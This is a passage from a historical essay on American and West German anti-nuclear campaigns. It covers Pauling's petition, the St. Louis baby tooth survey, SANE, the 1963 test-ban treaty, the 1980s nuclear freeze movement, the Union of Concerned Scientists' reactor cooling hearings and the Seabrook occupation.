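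Pauling (1957) told a colleague that "no organization was involved". Working without an organization made the petition fast and cheap, but it left signers with nothing to do next and made Pauling the target of complaints. According to the National Library of Medicine, Eisenhower lamented the interference of scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence". In 1960, Time objected that the petition did not mention inspection, and that Pauling had stated without qualification that tests would increase the number of children born with serious defects.

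The objection about inspection was sound, since the governments later spent years arguing over it. The petition's claims about genetics went little further than those of the Academy's panel, but Pauling's own went much further. In 1957 he claimed that tests had already killed 10,000 people or given them leukemia. According to History News Network's *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (2021), he later charged that tests through 1958 would eventually produce about a million seriously defective children. Such totals come from multiplying a tiny, uncertain risk by an enormous number of people, so a 20 percent error in the assumed risk would change the estimate of a million by 200,000 children.

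His opponents could be careless too. Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, wrote in *Life* that radiation from tests "may conceivably be helpful". Later estimates do not support this claim. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributed about 15,000 fatal cancers among Americans to worldwide fallout, without counting radiation from particles people had breathed in or swallowed. One economist estimated that the Nevada tests caused as many as 695,000 excess American deaths, which shows how little anyone could have known in 1957.

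### Commoner's committee and the baby teeth

Commoner had helped to write the petition, but he came to believe that scientists should supply accurate information that people could understand, and that citizens should decide what to do about it. Michael Egan's *Why Barry Commoner Matters* credits him with inventing the "science information movement". The movement's model was the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, founded in the spring of 1958. The Missouri Encyclopedia counts 185 charter members, including thirty-six doctors, twelve clergy and ninety-three women. Edna Gellhorn, a former president of the local League of Women Voters, organized the founding meeting. Virginia Brodine, a writer, edited the committee's journal and helped its scientists reach readers without scientific training.

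The committee's best-known project began that December. The biochemist Herman Kalckar had suggested in *Nature* that scientists could use baby teeth to measure how much radioactive material children absorbed. The crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it absorbs while forming, whereas the body slowly replaces bone. About a third of an incisor's crown forms before birth and the rest in infancy, so researchers could use a child's date of birth to tell when the exposure happened.

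Parents filled in a card giving the child's birth date, where the mother had lived, and whether the child had been bottle-fed or breast-fed. Volunteers numbered each tooth and sorted it by type, place and birth date. The chemist Harold Rosenthal's laboratory at Washington University then crushed the teeth in batches and measured the ratio of strontium-90 to calcium. In *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, Rosenthal found that the ratio in an incisor from a bottle-fed child was about 0.63 times the ratio in milk at the time, so a reading of 6.3 in a tooth implied about 10 in the milk.

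The physician Louise Reiss ran the collection, and women volunteers did most of the work. They sent forms to schools, libraries and drugstores and publicized the survey on children's television. Each donor received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". In the spring of 1960 the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week, and 10,000 teeth arrived in a month. By 1970 the survey had collected about 300,000 teeth.

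Reiss published the first results in *Science* in late 1961. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in the second half of 1951 contained 0.188 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The figure for children born three years later was 0.588. Rosenthal later found a peak of 10.6 in children born around the end of 1963. Accounts of the survey put the total rise at thirtyfold to a hundredfold, mainly because the early levels were so close to zero that the ratio depends on the starting year.

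Parents could not learn from the survey whether their children would fall ill. Yvonne Logan, who later ran the collection, wanted to follow the donors for ten to fifteen years, but testing single teeth accurately proved too difficult. After the survey ended, Rosenthal still described the biological effects of such strontium-90 levels as unknown. In 2011 Mangano and a colleague reported that men who had died of cancer by fifty had more than twice as much strontium-90 in their baby teeth as healthy men. They compared twenty teeth from the men who died with forty from the healthy men, and nobody has repeated the study.

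The committee was also less neutral than it looked. Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* notes that the committee never took an official position on testing, though many members opposed it. Alvarez and Mangano describe the survey as a deliberate combination of research and politics, and Commoner hoped it would speed a test ban. Measuring children's teeth was bound to alarm parents, however calmly the booklet explained the chemistry.

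Even so, official neutrality allowed a federal health agency to give $197,454 for the tooth survey's laboratory and schools to hand out its forms, which they could hardly have done for a petition against government policy. Pauling's appeal reached dozens of countries in eight months, while the survey took nearly three years to publish a result. But the petition relied on public trust in scientists' signatures, whereas the survey involved thousands of families in producing the evidence and gave them a reason to learn what it meant. It also left a trained group of volunteers in one city.

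### SANE and Women Strike for Peace

Neither Pauling nor Commoner had built a national organization to lobby for a test ban. In June 1957 the Quaker leader Clarence Pickett and Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, called twenty-seven people from business, science, labor, literature and the churches to a meeting in New York. They founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). The International Disarmament Institute's *SANE, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy* describes how they chose to concentrate on an international test ban. This was a much narrower goal than the world government Cousins had earlier supported.

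SANE announced itself on November 15, 1957, with a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*, and within six weeks twenty other newspapers had reprinted it. SANE also absorbed local groups that had started independently, such as a Palo Alto committee founded by the physicist Albert Baez and a Connecticut group whose two founders, both young mothers, had gathered about 2,000 signatures in two weeks. By the summer of 1958 it had about 25,000 members in 130 chapters. That year, pacifists who wanted direct action tried to sail a small ship, the *Golden Rule*, into the Pacific test zone, but court orders and the Coast Guard stopped them.

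Women peace activists founded Women Strike for Peace in 1961. Like SANE, it picketed, petitioned, lobbied and held rallies for a test ban. Concern about milk had already drawn women into the debate because they fed their families, and nine women in Chicago had organized parent-teacher meetings on fallout. But concern for children did not always lead women to oppose testing. One woman wrote to the *Washington Post* that she feared fallout for her children but feared the fall of democracy more.

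In 1960, a few days before a rally in Madison Square Garden, Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat on the Senate's internal security subcommittee, began investigating communists in SANE's New York branch. An inquiry by SANE's own leaders found that some members did have communist affiliations, according to EBSCO. Cousins and the board wanted SANE to be respectable, so they decided not to fight. That November they ended the New York groups' charters and set up new neighborhood committees that barred communists. Many members resented having to reapply and left.

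The accusations continued after the purge. In March 1961, four months after SANE had dissolved its New York groups, the subcommittee's chairman, James Eastland, accused SANE of being a victim of communist methods. He cited nine local chairmen who had refused to answer questions, The Harvard Crimson reported. SANE had lost committed organizers in New York, where it began, much as the atomic scientists' information committee had lost its staff in 1946.

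Pauling, by contrast, refused in June 1960 when the subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped to collect his signatures, saying, "My conscience will not allow me to protect myself" at their expense. The subcommittee accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" in March 1961, the same month as Eastland's attack on SANE. As a famous chemist, Pauling could defy senators more easily than SANE, which depended on newspapers and donors. But he had not sacrificed anyone to avoid public condemnation, and he received much the same condemnation as SANE did.

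### The treaty of 1963

*Nuclear Protest Movements*, an encyclopedia article, says that public protest in the United States and abroad contributed substantially to the first pause in testing, in 1958. The tooth survey started in December, after the moratorium began on October 31, although the Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably played a part too. The three nuclear powers hurried to test before the moratorium. The United States alone carried out seventy-seven tests in the first ten months of 1958, so fallout rose during the year after testing stopped. Protest had helped to bring about the pause, but it could not prevent governments from resuming tests in 1961.

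The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 changed the leaders' own view of the danger, and Robey treats the treaty as partly a result of the crisis. In July 1963 the three powers agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The Geneva talks had stalled over how to verify compliance, and allowing underground tests avoided the hardest part of that problem.

Campaigners had nevertheless reached the president. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, discussed the tooth results with him, and Reiss's son remembers Kennedy phoning his mother in the spring of 1962, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand*. Kennedy spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" when he announced the agreement. Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, testified in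 August to the Senate, which approved the treaty by a wide margin.

Commoner believed that informed letter-writers had decided the Senate vote. He recalled that senators were impressed by constituents who could spell strontium-90 and explain why it was dangerous. But he was judging his own method more than thirty years later, and Kennedy had wanted a treaty before the letters arrived. The treaty banned the tests that put strontium in milk, as the campaign had demanded, but those were also the easiest tests to detect, so its terms are weak evidence of the campaign's influence. The crisis and the diplomacy explain better why Moscow and Washington agreed in 1963. The campaign contributed most clearly at home, where it had made ending fallout popular enough for Kennedy to present the treaty as a protection for children. Polls had long shown large majorities for a ban that bound both sides and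 strong opposition to the United States stopping alone.

The same argument made the movement hard to sustain. People had joined to reduce the strontium in their children's bones, and within four years of the treaty the average level in baby teeth had fallen by half. Underground tests and a growing arsenal did not frighten parents in the same way. *Nuclear Protest Movements* adds that relations with the Soviet Union seemed to be improving, and that many of the remaining activists turned to opposing the Vietnam War after 1965. SANE survived in reduced form. A campaign for disarmament would have needed members who cared about the weapons as much as the fallout, but the advertisements had mostly recruited people who cared more about the fallout.

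In St. Louis the scientists' committee renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and moved on to other kinds of pollution. In 2001 Washington University staff found about 100,000 untested teeth in storage. Between 2021 and 2024 researchers enrolled 5,361 of the original tooth donors in a study of a different radioactive hazard in the same city, *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*.

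## The nuclear weapons freeze, 1980 to 1987

After 1963 opponents of nuclear weapons could no longer point to new fallout in children's milk, and arms control again became a subject for specialists. In 1980 one of those specialists wrote a demand for a nuclear weapons freeze that was short enough to fit on a placard. Within four years voters in nine states had endorsed it, the House of Representatives had passed a version of it, and the Democratic Party had put it in its platform. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze, and scholars still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to the treaties the two countries signed instead.

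### Forsberg's proposal

In her twenties, Randall Forsberg took a job as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. According to *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Baker, 2018), the papers she handled there shocked her into making a career of explaining nuclear weapons to the public. She studied military policy at MIT and founded a research institute in Massachusetts.

By 1979 American peace groups were calling on the United States to stop producing nuclear weapons unilaterally. That December Forsberg spoke to Mobilization for Survival, a coalition that also opposed nuclear power. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that she told the activists that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". Her institute and three religious peace groups published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms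 Race* in April 1980. It proposed a freeze that each side could verify, under which neither would test, build or deploy any more nuclear weapons, or any more of the missiles and aircraft meant mainly to carry them. Negotiated reductions would follow.

Forsberg explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". Previous agreements had set separate ceilings for different kinds of weapon, which only specialists could evaluate, but anyone could understand a call to stop. The demand was bilateral because Americans distrusted the Soviet Union, and in the 1950s most of them had opposed a unilateral halt to nuclear tests.

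The demand also rested on Forsberg's technical argument that the two arsenals were roughly equal, but that each side was developing missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles before launch. These "counterforce" weapons make a crisis more dangerous because a government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire them early. Neither side could perfect them without tests. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, a 1982 article in *Scientific American*, she argued that the freeze had to cover everything because a complete halt would be easier to verify. Any additional missile violates a freeze, whereas inspectors enforcing a ceiling must count missiles and argue about which ones are new.

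### What the specialists thought it left out

Many arms-control specialists doubted that the freeze could become a treaty. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* (1985) notes that nobody had produced an authoritative, detailed text. Some aircraft and cruise missiles could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and negotiators would have to decide whether to ban them. Warheads contain tritium, half of which decays in about twelve years, so each country would need to keep some reactors running to replace it. Forsberg had suggested solutions to both problems, including one-for-one replacement of the aircraft, but each made the demand more complicated.

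Other objections were about strategy. Forsberg's freeze did not restrict air defenses or antisubmarine systems, so the Soviet Union could improve those while American bombers and submarines stayed as they were. It would also have stopped both countries from replacing vulnerable land-based missiles with safer ones, and it did not require any reductions. President Carter had signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, but the Senate had never ratified it. Some of the treaty's supporters feared that the freeze would distract from a good agreement that already existed.

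The Reagan administration instead objected that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would make its lead permanent. The Soviet Union did have more and larger land-based missiles, but the United States had more warheads in total and many more long-range bombers. In *Physics Today* in January 1983, the Princeton researchers Feiveson and von Hippel observed that Reagan had counterforce weapons in mind when he rejected the freeze.

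Some specialists who doubted that the freeze would work as a treaty endorsed it anyway to push Reagan into negotiating. Others tried to supply the missing details. In September 1982 the Federation of American Scientists (1982), founded by atomic scientists in 1945, published a chart on verification and urged its readers to work out what a freeze could cover. The critics were probably right that a complete freeze would have taken years to negotiate, but Forsberg had chosen it as a demand that could get millions of people to take part.

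### From western Massachusetts to Central Park

Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace groups, then churches and other large organizations, then the wider public, and only then enter electoral politics. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts ignored this sequence and put the freeze on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts, which dismayed the movement's leaders. Local activists, including Randy Kehler, a former schoolteacher and Vietnam War conscientious objector, worked to avoid an embarrassing defeat. The freeze carried 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it and won by 59 percent to 41 across the three districts. Cortright, who ran the disarmament group SANE during the 1980s, notes that the freeze won in districts that also voted for Reagan.

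The campaign held its first national conference at Georgetown University in March 1981 and chose Kehler as coordinator. Pacifists and longtime critics of military spending led the meeting, but they wanted a movement that would appeal to people unlike themselves. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put the headquarters in St. Louis.

Members then took the freeze to their existing organizations and meetings. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for it. According to Wittner, every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations backed it, as did the AFL-CIO and 25 national unions, although American labor had generally been hawkish. However, Cortright recalls that the Catholic bishops' pastoral letter called for a halt to the arms race but avoided the word "freeze", an omission some activists considered a setback.

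Experts still played a large part in the freeze campaign. Physicians for Social Responsibility and the Union of Concerned Scientists explained what nuclear war would do, and Thomas Halsted, the physicians' director, complained that the administration was offering "pronouncements that nuclear weapons are usable and that nuclear wars are winnable". The atomic scientists had given similar lectures in 1946, but had advised their listeners to form discussion groups. In 1982, people who heard a doctor describe the burns from a nuclear attack could collect signatures for the next town meeting.

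On June 12, 1982, nearly a million people marched to Central Park in New York under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs". It was the largest political demonstration in the country's history until then. The campaign also delivered 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

### The 1982 ballots

Wisconsin became the first state to approve a freeze measure, on September 14. On November 2 the question was on the ballot in nine more states, the District of Columbia and dozens of cities and counties, so about a third of American voters could answer it. The Michigan Daily (1982) reported the campaign's count as 10,765,000 votes to 7,170,000, or 60 percent in favor. Of the nine states, only Arizona voted no, by about three to two.

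The freeze won by roughly three to one in Massachusetts, with 66 percent of the vote in New Jersey and 57 percent in Michigan, but by only about five to four in Montana. The closest win was in California, where it received 52.3 percent, according to official figures from UC Law SF (1982). The physicist Owen Chamberlain, a Nobel laureate, wrote in favor of the California measure, and Reagan had gone to his home state in July to warn that a freeze would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". The results suggest that determined opposition from a popular president could considerably reduce support for the freeze, although California may also have differed from New Jersey in other ways.

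Voting for the freeze committed voters to little, since the measures were advisory and several only required a state official to write to Washington. The results showed which way people leaned but not how much they cared, and a voter could favor the freeze and also vote for a senator who wanted every new missile. The campaign behind the measures was more substantial. In Oregon it had four paid staff members and otherwise relied on volunteers, with help from churches and environmental groups. By then at least two-thirds of congressional districts had active freeze groups, far more than the test-ban movement ever had.

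The White House organized against the ballot measures. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that he had chaired a group from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, and had sent its members around the country to attack the freeze. On November 11 Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped to "instigate" the campaign, citing two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control, and an FBI report declassified the following March supported him.

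Such charges had done far more damage to SANE in 1960. This time the demand applied to the Soviet Union as well, and the campaign's supporters included the Catholic bishops and the American Nurses Association, who were hard to portray as Soviet dupes. The campaign also did not expel anyone to appease its accusers. Support averaged 72 percent across five polls in 1983, almost exactly the same as in 1982.

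### How Congress adopted the freeze

In its founding strategy, the campaign had warned that entering national politics too early would do more harm than good. But on March 10, 1982, Democrat Edward Kennedy and Republican Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate, and Democrat Edward Markey and Republican Silvio Conte introduced an identical one in the House. Cortright argues that once such people were speaking for the freeze, the movement could hardly stay out of national politics.

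The demand for a freeze began to soften at once. Forsberg had called on the two governments to adopt one. Kennedy and Hatfield wanted them to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze", which left the timing to a president who opposed the idea. Reagan then endorsed a rival resolution by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner that also called for a "freeze", but only after reductions had brought the two sides to equal and much lower levels. The administration could build its new missiles in the meantime. In August 1982 the House chose a version of that approach over the original freeze by 204 votes to 202.

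Freeze supporters hoped that the midterm elections would change the result. That April, the Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) had predicted a "nuclear right to life movement" that could punish legislators who opposed it, much as anti-abortion voters did. After the Democrats gained about 25 House seats in November, the Council for a Livable World, the campaign fund that Leo Szilard had started in 1962, claimed partial credit for defeating eleven opponents of the freeze. Unemployment of 10.1 percent probably explains most of the Democratic gains. CBS polling reported in the Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982) found that 55 percent of new House members favored the freeze, against 49 percent of incumbents. The shift was useful because the House had divided almost evenly, but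 it was not the punishment the federation had envisioned.

Opponents in the new House delayed the resolution for weeks and loaded it with amendments rather than trying to defeat it outright. One amendment would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time, and another protected "a vigorous program" of weapons research and safety improvements. According to Cortright, the text grew from 16 lines to 152. Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, told his colleagues that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution". On May 4, 1983, the House passed it by 278 votes to 149, and both sides claimed victory. The Senate effectively killed the freeze on October 31, when it voted 58 to 40 to set aside Kennedy's version.

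The vote let members of Congress support the freeze without giving anything up, and some of them also voted for the MX, a large new missile with ten warheads. Cortright concedes that the final text was almost meaningless but counts its passage as a gain, because the administration's fight against it showed the public that the freeze mattered. He may be right, but the publicity also gave people who had collected signatures for two years the false impression that Congress had acted.

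### Local groups and the national office

Many local activists had distrusted the move to Washington from the start, and the muddled wording confirmed their doubts. The national campaign's job was to support state and local groups, and it had not prepared for a long fight over amendments. But if it had refused to take part, legislators would have decided what "freeze" meant without it.

At a conference in December 1983, the campaign's representatives tried to return to the original demand. They proposed a "quick freeze", in which Congress would suspend funding for testing warheads, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and antisatellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. The proposal was binding and specific, and it would have forced members who supported the MX to choose between the missile and the freeze. This made it harder for politicians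 to pretend to support the freeze. Support in Congress shrank, which showed how few firm supporters the movement had.

Another disagreement, over tactics, never went away. A writer for Waging Nonviolence who went to jail for protesting at the Livermore weapons laboratory remembers that the freeze campaign seemed wary of civil disobedience. His circle distrusted the campaign because it seemed keener to halt the arms race than to abolish nuclear weapons, and thought the United States should dismantle its weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Forsberg had excluded that position by insisting on a bilateral demand. In 1986 freeze campaigners, led by a strong group in Oregon, formed American Peace Test to organize mass trespassing at the Nevada Test Site. By 1988 police had arrested more than 13,000 people there, including the freeze campaign's director, Jane Gruenebaum. By then the national office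 and the direct-action wing were no longer far apart.

### The 1984 election

All the major Democratic candidates for president in 1984 endorsed the freeze. Gary Hart and Walter Mondale competed over who was its stronger champion. Many activists had preferred Alan Cranston, who dropped out early. Freeze supporters among the convention delegates helped win a platform promising temporary, mutual moratoria on several kinds of testing and deployment, leading to a full freeze. The freeze campaign also set up a political action committee, Freeze Voter, which mobilized thousands of volunteers for Mondale and for congressional candidates.

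Reagan won 49 states in 1984. Seventy percent of Americans supported the freeze, but it did little for Mondale, who endorsed it, because it was not a high priority for most voters. The 1980 vote in western Massachusetts had already shown this. Kehler took that vote as proof that people could vote for Reagan without endorsing the arms race. He was right, but it also meant that supporting the freeze did not stop them from voting for Reagan.

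Reagan had also made the choice easier for them. In his 1984 State of the Union address he declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, shortly before the election. Kehler said that the Reagan elected in 1984 "was quite different from the Ronald Reagan of 1980". The historian Henry Maar believes Mondale's defeat did the freeze campaign "irreparable damage". Press coverage had already fallen sharply after 1983, and the movement's alliance with Mondale tied its remaining reputation to a candidate who lost badly.

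### Did the freeze change Reagan's policy?

Nobody disputes that Reagan changed his approach to nuclear arms. He had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated, and his officials had talked about prevailing in a nuclear war, but in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

Wittner's best evidence that the movement was responsible comes from its opponents. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". McFarlane said they feared it would undermine support in Congress for new weapons and might affect the 1984 election. The timing is also consistent with Wittner's view. On April 17, 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan said in public for the first time that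 a nuclear war could not be won, and added, addressing protesters, "I'm with you." Cortright emphasizes that this change of tone came three years before Mikhail Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev cannot have caused it.

This evidence is strong for Reagan's language but weaker for his policy, since officials who fear a movement can respond by changing only their speeches. The arms talks that Reagan opened in June 1982 remained largely deadlocked until Gorbachev took power, which is the main reason others give Gorbachev the credit. Wittner answers that the movement had influenced Gorbachev too, and quotes him saying in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar organizations. But Gorbachev was speaking to the *Washington Post* and had good reason to compliment the Western public. His decisions are better evidence, since he halted Soviet nuclear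 tests in August 1985, as Western campaigners had asked, and kept meeting their leaders.

Reagan's own beliefs are another explanation. In the fall of 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Wittner reads this as the effect of protest, and Reagan's concern about arms control as an issue supports that reading. Yet the freeze campaign had not asked for abolition, and Shultz was horrified. Political pressure may explain why Reagan wanted to make an offer, but the idea of offering abolition seems to have been his own.

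According to History News Network, Reagan recalled that in 1981 his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted early negotiations partly because support for unilateral disarmament was growing in West Germany and other European countries. Reagan committed to talks on intermediate-range missiles that May, when the American freeze campaign had only just held its first conference. By this account, European opposition influenced him before the American campaign did.

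The most common rival account is that American military spending forced the Soviet Union to give in. In remarks quoted in ZNetwork, George Bush said that if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers, we'd still have the Cold War today". The cost of competing may well have encouraged Gorbachev to negotiate, but it does not explain why Reagan started to sound like his critics in 1982, when the build-up had barely begun.

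The MX missile is the clearest case of grassroots pressure affecting policy. In December 1982 Congress withheld the money to start producing it. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway 1983) describes this as the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. Several members, including Al Gore, then offered to support the missile in exchange for a more serious effort at arms control, and by late 1983 the White House had accepted a more flexible negotiating position. Activists hated the bargain, but it shows how a movement could influence a president who rejected its demand. Its members pressed legislators, who controlled money the president needed. Congress eventually paid for 50 missiles instead of the planned 200. Ranchers, the Mormon Church and a taxpayers' union also opposed the MX, so the freeze movement cannot be credited with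 the whole reduction.

Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that officials' interviews and memoirs are a poor guide to the influence of protest, because leaders prefer to credit themselves. He looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests, and considers the return to arms control in the early 1980s one of them. On this account, that return gave Gorbachev room to continue reforms that ended the Cold War. The freeze movement and Gorbachev are then complementary explanations, since the movement made it easier for him to find a partner. This fits the evidence better than the larger claims on either side, though it leaves open whether Reagan would have reached the same point on his own a year or two later.

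Meyer also explains why winning some influence weakened the movement. Once institutions seem able to manage a problem again, protest looks less necessary, even if the problem remains. Congress had passed something called a freeze and American negotiators were in Geneva, so many supporters could reasonably stop protesting. Meyer adds that simple demands unite people but leave them poorly equipped to supervise complicated negotiations. The specialists had warned in 1982 that the freeze lacked details, and legislators filled them in to suit themselves.

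### The merger with SANE

The arms-control lobby grew for a while after Mondale's defeat. When Gorbachev stopped testing, SANE and the freeze campaign collected more than a million signatures in three months asking Reagan to do the same. Membership in SANE and similar groups peaked in 1986, and that August the House voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, but the Senate did not agree.

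In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, which had led the drive against nuclear fallout thirty years earlier. The new organization, SANE/Freeze, later became Peace Action, which Wittner described in 2010 as the country's largest grassroots disarmament group. It had far fewer supporters than the campaign had in 1982, but it kept local chapters experienced in lobbying members of Congress.

Those chapters won the movement's clearest victory after the Cold War ended. Oregon Peaceworks, the state group behind American Peace Test, persuaded a local Democratic legislator named Mike Kopetski to run for Congress and took him to a protest at the test site. He lost narrowly in 1988 and won in 1990. The following year he introduced a bill to suspend nuclear testing, and Hatfield, still in the Senate ten years after his freeze resolution, led the effort there. The final version imposed a nine-month moratorium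 and called for an end to all tests after 1996. President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure, but its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included $500 million for a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and he signed the bill on October 2, 1992. The Senate rejected a permanent test-ban treaty in 1999, but the United States had not resumed testing when Cortright was writing in 2024.

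## Opposition to nuclear power in the United States and West Germany

The campaign against nuclear power was already large when Randall Forsberg proposed the weapons freeze, and some groups worked on both. Opponents of reactors had an advantage over opponents of missiles because a company that wants to build a reactor needs a site, a license, a loan and customers, and can lose any of them. In the United States and West Germany, local protesters worked with counter-experts, credentialed specialists who help challengers dispute an official or industry position. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978 but kept running most of those they had. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

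### The Union of Concerned Scientists and the cooling hearings

In spring 1971 Daniel Ford, a young economics graduate working at Harvard, saw a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily record. The public had thirty days to request a hearing on whether Boston Edison could operate its new Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, recount that Ford took the matter to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The group had formed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, particularly in Vietnam and the arms race. It filed a petition hours before the deadline.

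Its scientists soon looked beyond Pilgrim and asked whether reactors' emergency cooling systems could prevent the fuel from overheating. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the fragments of split atoms are still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency system has about a minute to flood the core before the fuel overheats. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied mainly on computer models to show that this system would work. In late 1970 and early 1971, its researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break.

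A power reactor's core is twelve feet long, and the tests differed greatly from real conditions, according to *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor. But nobody had expected the result, which cast doubt on the models. The AEC tried to keep it quiet, and in June 1971 issued interim safety standards that, according to Primack and von Hippel, every operating reactor could already meet. In July the union explained the tests at a press conference, and NBC and CBS reported the story that evening.

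Challenging the standards themselves was harder. Henry Kendall, a physicist who became the union's main technical specialist, later admitted that he had at first been unsure of basic differences between the two main types of reactor. But the union could make its case without matching the AEC's knowledge if it found a bad assumption. The models assumed that the core would keep its shape, yet in experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, fuel rods had swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak. The AEC had cut off money for those experiments in June. When Ford, Kendall and a colleague visited Oak Ridge in November, they were surprised that the laboratory's safety researchers shared their doubts.

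The AEC opened national hearings on emergency cooling in January 1972, hoping to avoid repeating the same argument over every reactor. Sixty citizens' groups took part as a single body, with the union as their "technical arm" (Ford and Kendall 1974). Ford questioned the witnesses. Industry lawyers objected that he had never studied physics in college, and a member of the hearing board called him an "instant expert". He was a lay expert in a group of credentialed scientists, and he had time for the hearings while the professors had to teach.

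The best evidence came from the AEC's employees. After the groups' lawyer threatened to sue, the commission released memos by Morris Rosen, a branch head in its reactor standards division, arguing that the models could not support licensing decisions. An Oak Ridge metallurgist testified that many colleagues were worried and, when challenged, named twenty-eight of them. The commission moved Rosen to an advisory job. An Idaho safety manager also lost his post after testifying that headquarters had censored his laboratory's reports, although officials denied that this was a reprisal.

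The hearings lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages. They led to what the NRC's historians call "small but important revisions" in the rules, but their larger effect was to damage the AEC's reputation. In 1974 Congress divided the agency and gave regulation to the new NRC. Critics had demanded this for years, but President Nixon had also wanted a new agency that would license reactors faster. Five years later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and about half the core melted. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and turned it down. The union had been right that the experts were overconfident, though it had described a different kind of accident.

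### California's 1976 vote

Opponents of nuclear power in California put Proposition 15 on the June 1976 ballot. It would have blocked new reactors and cut the output of existing ones unless Congress removed the limit on the industry's liability for accidents and the state legislature found, by a two-thirds vote, that the safety systems worked and that there was a safe way to store waste. Three General Electric engineers resigned to campaign for it. Utilities and reactor manufacturers paid for most of the opposition, and the measure lost by about two to one. Six more states rejected similar measures that November.

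Voters probably found the demand hard to support because few of them could judge a cooling system and the measure threatened power stations that already supplied their electricity. But it put pressure on the California legislature, which passed a milder law days before the vote. The law barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. There was no approved method, so the law worked as a moratorium, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The campaign lost the election badly but helped to win much of what it wanted on new plants.

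### Seabrook and the limits of consensus

The Clamshell Alliance formed in 1976 to stop a plant at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast. It relied less on technical argument than the union did. Before an occupation, members trained in small "affinity groups". The Harvard Crimson reported that these groups carried enough food and medical supplies for up to four days. Each group sent a representative to larger meetings, and decisions required consensus, meaning that nobody objected strongly enough to block them.

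On April 30, 1977, more than 2,000 people occupied the Seabrook site. In the Clamshell Alliance's *Clam Magic* (2023), a participant remembers that they spent hours making decisions in a parking lot until the police came, and that Governor Meldrim Thomson arrived by helicopter in battle fatigues. The police arrested 1,414 people, and the state held many of them in National Guard armories for two weeks (INPUT Archive's *Seabrook 1977* documents the occupation on film). The detention helped the organizers. According to the Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook*, the prisoners held workshops on the energy industry, formed new affinity groups and put on a talent show with guardsmen as judges. Most of them went home knowing people from all over New England who were ready to occupy the site again.

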